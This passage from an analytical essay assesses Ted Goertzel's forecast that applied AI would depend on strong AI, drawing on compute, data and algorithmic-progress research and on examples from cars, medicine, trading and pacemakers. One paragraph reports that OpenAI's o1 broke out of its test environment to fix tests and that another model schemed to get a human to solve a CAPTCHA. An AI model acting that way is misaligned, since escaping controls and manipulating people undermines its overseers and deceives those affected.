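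Narrow research also contributed a great deal. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, mainly as a better way to translate. OpenAI, which wanted to build general AI, then trained larger and larger transformers on general text. This is probably the closest match in the history of AI to the merging of strong and applied AI that Goertzel predicted, although he expected strong AI to influence applied AI more than the reverse.

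The third reading depends only on whether the resulting system is general, not on what anyone intended. Language models also fit Goertzel's idea of merging on this reading, since they often pass arithmetic or database searches to narrow programs and use the results. But unless generality is tested separately from independence, for example by counting the unrelated kinds of task one system can do, this reading makes the thesis true by definition.

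### Whether large language models count

In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 3*), Ben Goertzel called it "an open question" how far gradual improvements to the narrow systems of the time could lead towards human-level AGI. By 2023 he had a firmer view of language models, arguing in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that gradually improving them was not a workable route to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He traced many of their weaknesses to their basic architecture, but thought they could become an important part of a larger design.

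Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took the opposite position in the same year in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the leading models were already general in the ways that matter most, since one model could handle many topics, languages and tasks, including tasks its makers had not planned for. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as an early general-purpose computer despite its many limitations.

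The two sides disagree mainly about what "general" should mean, and less about what the models can do. Ben Goertzel judges a system by how its mind works and whether it could reach the human level, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judge it by the range of things it does. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* treats generality as a matter of degree, with each model in OpenAI's GPT series more general than the one before. Ted Goertzel's title, which refers only to "more general" AI, fits this view. By that standard, language models easily count as more general AI, even if his son Ben is right that they will never be enough for human-level AGI.

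Language models have also begun to act as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives two examples from OpenAI. The model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another model thought up a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. These are anecdotes, but no pacemaker or trading program could have found such steps. The examples suggest that general systems can be the independent agents Goertzel had in mind, at least for work done on a computer. They don't show that only general systems can, because neither compares the model with specialised software for the same job.

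## The forecast of ten to twenty-five years, and how it has fared

Goertzel forecast that AI would become "increasingly dependent on contributions from strong AI" for at least a decade and more likely for 25 years. Counting from the 2014 journal issue, the shorter period ended in 2024 and the longer one will end in 2039. He repeated the words "next decade" in the 2016 book. Counting from then would make both dates two years later, but the first decade would still be almost over.

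The forecast gives no date for a human-level machine, but Goertzel had earlier worked on a survey that asked experts for one.

### The 2009 survey

In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Ben Goertzel, the risk researcher Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel reported on a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. They asked respondents when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond the human level.

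According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. AI Impacts warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic. A 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, which Goertzel and his co-authors cite, supports the warning. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent answered "never" and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years.

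The optimists have done better so far. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a language model at the same time and then say which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. That doesn't quite settle the survey question, because the organizers had encouraged any respondents who asked about the test to imagine one lasting an hour, which would be harder for a chatbot to pass by trickery.

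The 25-year forecast runs until 2039, one year before the survey's median date. Goertzel doesn't mention the survey in either abstract and gives other reasons for his optimism, though he may have had it in mind.

### Computing power

Goertzel's first reason for thinking the time was right for a merger, the growth of computing power, has held up best.

The research group Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train each notable AI model. Its largest estimate for 2014 is about 3 × 10²⁰, for the language model SNM-skip. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 1.7 million times as large.

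Most of this growth came from companies spending more money, and only a small part from cheaper chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year, while the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold. Performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. These two increases multiply to a little over fivefold.

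The experts surveyed in 2009 had not expected money to matter so much. When asked to imagine $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion in some copies of the survey, because of a typing error), they changed their predictions by only a few years. Several thought that so much money would slow research by drawing scholars into administration. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) noted in *How long until human-level AI?* that the respondents were especially skeptical of massive funding for only a few approaches. Funding later followed roughly that pattern, as a handful of companies spent billions of dollars on large neural networks.

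### Data

Training data grew quickly too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds 3.7-fold for language models. The largest language dataset on Epoch's list for 2014 had 42 billion data points, mostly words or parts of words. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion, about 860 times as many.

"Data streams" suggests a continuous flow from cameras, sensors and markets, which would suit Goertzel's cases. Language models, however, were trained mostly on text that people had already put on the internet, and the quality of that text seems to have mattered at least as much as its quantity. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that better data had improved recent models far more than most improvements in their design had.

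*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that separated the effects of newer training text from those of newer model designs. The experimenters took a published design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. They then measured how much less computation a newer design or collection needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests. The newer text cut the computation by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

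The experimenters point out that these models were tiny by current standards and that careful selection of text may matter less for large ones. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to train much larger models without the process breaking down.

### The logic of intelligence

Goertzel's third reason is the hardest to judge, because "better understanding" could mean a theory of how minds work or just practical skill in building software. Practical skill certainly improved. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. But they concluded that growth in computation had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

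Much of the improvement in methods may also come from very few ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes, the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. DeepMind found that balance in 2022 without needing a theory of intelligence, by training more than 400 models of different sizes and fitting curves to the results.

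Both changes save more computation as models grow, so their contribution can't be fully separated from that of computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of this research, puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 6.3-fold in a very small training run and 26-fold in one thirty times larger. The estimates for full-sized models are much less certain because they extrapolate about 100,000 times beyond the largest experiment. The review also notes that models had improved over the previous year although the computation used to train them had grown little, which is a problem for any account based on computing power alone. Better data seems the more likely explanation.

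The computer scientist Richard Sutton would not have been surprised that theory played such a small part. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI researchers working on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of the task into their programs. This helped at first but later held back progress. These programs were overtaken by general methods that could use ever more computation to search through possibilities or learn from data.

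Sutton's argument counts against Goertzel's third reason, since it suggests that researchers did better when they stopped trying to write the logic of intelligence into their software. But it supports Goertzel's broader expectation that general approaches would displace narrow ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that people still contribute a great deal of insight. Standard image-recognition networks, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture.

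Computing power therefore contributed the most, followed by data, and a theoretical understanding of intelligence contributed little. Goertzel correctly named the two most important ingredients, although many people who followed technology in 2014 would have named them too.

### What would count as failure

The article just before Goertzel's in the special issue, by Armstrong and colleagues, is a guide to judging such forecasts. They count any statement about future AI as a prediction if it could turn out to be false, and they sort predictions into dated outcomes, conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field. Goertzel makes a general claim about the field and gives dates for how long it will hold.

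There is reason to be wary of Goertzel's dates. In a collection of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012, more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts, non-experts and people whose predictions had already failed all favored that range. Goertzel's upper figure of 25 years is at the far end of it. He was estimating how long a trend would last, not when AI would arrive, but neither abstract includes a calculation that supports ten or 25 years rather than, say, five or 40.

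Goertzel reached his forecast by taking what Armstrong and colleagues call the outside view, which means grouping several examples and assuming they follow the same trend. They report evidence that this can improve accuracy, at least in some fields. They also advise making the grouping explicit, which Goertzel did by naming his six cases. Beyond those cases, however, the forecast depends on his judgement, and they find no reason to trust a non-expert's judgement about AI. An outsider's prediction has to be judged on its argument alone. To avoid being influenced by an author's reputation, they suggest imagining that somebody else wrote the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury. Doing so sets aside both Goertzel's background as a sociologist and his son's standing in the field.

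Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish grind, meaning progress that comes reliably from effort and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years when the article appeared. Goertzel relied on both. He could reasonably expect grind to keep increasing computing power, but he had no way of knowing when someone would have the insight to invent a design that made good use of it.

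Another of their tests is whether a prediction would still have come true if history had gone slightly differently. If OpenAI had run out of money in 2018, pacemakers would be much the same today, but general-purpose models, each of which can do many different tasks, might have reached hospitals and cars several years later. Goertzel's forecast depended on a few companies' decisions, which no history of pacemakers or trading could have revealed.

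The forecast's biggest weakness is vagueness. It is unclear, for example, whether trading counts as dependent on strong AI if a trading firm's lawyers use a chatbot to summarize contracts. A fair test needs a stricter rule, and a reasonable one is that strong AI must help with the main job of the application: driving the car, treating the patient, choosing the trade or pacing the heart. Under that rule, the forecast fails for any application whose main advances since 2014 came from specialised systems.

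### Cars and medicine

Self-driving cars have changed the most. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The service began two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't have required general-purpose language models. Waymo used detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and neural networks trained for driving.

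Waymo later made use of a general-purpose model. In December 2025 it described a part of its software that it had trained with the help of Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for instance, the lane beside it may be clear but still a bad place to drive. Goertzel seems to have had this kind of unforeseen event in mind. Waymo uses its large models to train smaller ones that run in the car, so the system is still a specialised driver, but it draws on general knowledge.

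In medicine, specialised programs have made the clearest progress in reading images. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on a Swedish trial in which nearly 106,000 women had mammograms. Radiologists who used an AI program that can only read mammograms found 29 percent more cancers than those working without it, and had 44 percent fewer scans to read.

Giving advice is a broader task, for which general-purpose models have largely replaced the expert systems of the 1970s. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records found that these clinicians made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment, though patients did not report significantly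 better outcomes. The results call for some caution because OpenAI took part in the study. Language models also avoid the problem that defeated the early systems, since nobody has to enter their medical knowledge rule by rule.

### Trading, pacemakers and the other two

Trading supports Goertzel's forecast much less. The fastest trading programs act within millionths of a second, while a large language model usually needs a second or more to answer, so it can't replace them. It can help with slower work, such as reading company reports. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, large general-purpose models made up 17 percent of the uses of AI in British financial firms, but that figure covers many activities besides trading.

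Such models have had mixed results when trading by themselves. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts, and four had lost money after about two weeks. One short contest in a volatile market is weak evidence of their skill. Trading has arguably done more for general AI than general AI has done for trading, since the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded and funded DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers of general-purpose models.

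Pacemakers have become smaller, and some no longer need wires. In 2025 engineers at Northwestern University described a temporary pacemaker smaller than a grain of rice, tested in animals and in donated human hearts. A patch on the chest detects a slow or irregular heartbeat and flashes a light through the skin to switch the pacemaker on. The advance is in materials and electronics, and the logic is hardly more complicated than that of pacemakers in the 1960s.

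In surveillance, specialised programs still match faces and number plates, but general models that handle both images and text now let people search video by describing what they want to find. No government is known to have put an AI model in charge of planning a national economy.

The table applies the three possible meanings of "contributions from strong AI" to the main job of each application.

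| Application | Designs from the AGI community | Methods from research aimed at generality | A general system, adapted or used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | No | Partly, and only recently | Partly, for rare scenes |
| Medicine: reading images | No | Arguable | Mostly no |
| Medicine: advice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trading | No | Arguable | Little |
| Pacemakers | No | No | No |
| Surveillance and sousveillance | No | Partly | Partly, for searching video |
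| Economic planning | No | No | No |

The "arguable" entries concern neural networks. Some of the people who developed them hoped to discover how learning works in general, but they demonstrated their methods on narrow tasks such as reading handwritten digits. Someone who counts all of this work as research aimed at generality can find a contribution from it in most of the six applications, but counting so broadly makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

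The forecast has so far failed everywhere under the first meaning. Under the other two, it has come true for medical advice and partly true for cars and surveillance. The timing also fits Goertzel's forecast poorly. He expected dependence on strong AI to grow throughout the decade after 2014, but for most of that time these applications advanced through specialised systems, and general-purpose models began to matter only near the end of the decade.

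That late start leaves 13 years for the longer forecast to come true. His choice of cases may understate how far the trend has gone, because dependence on general-purpose models has grown fastest in programming and office work, which were not among the six applications he studied.
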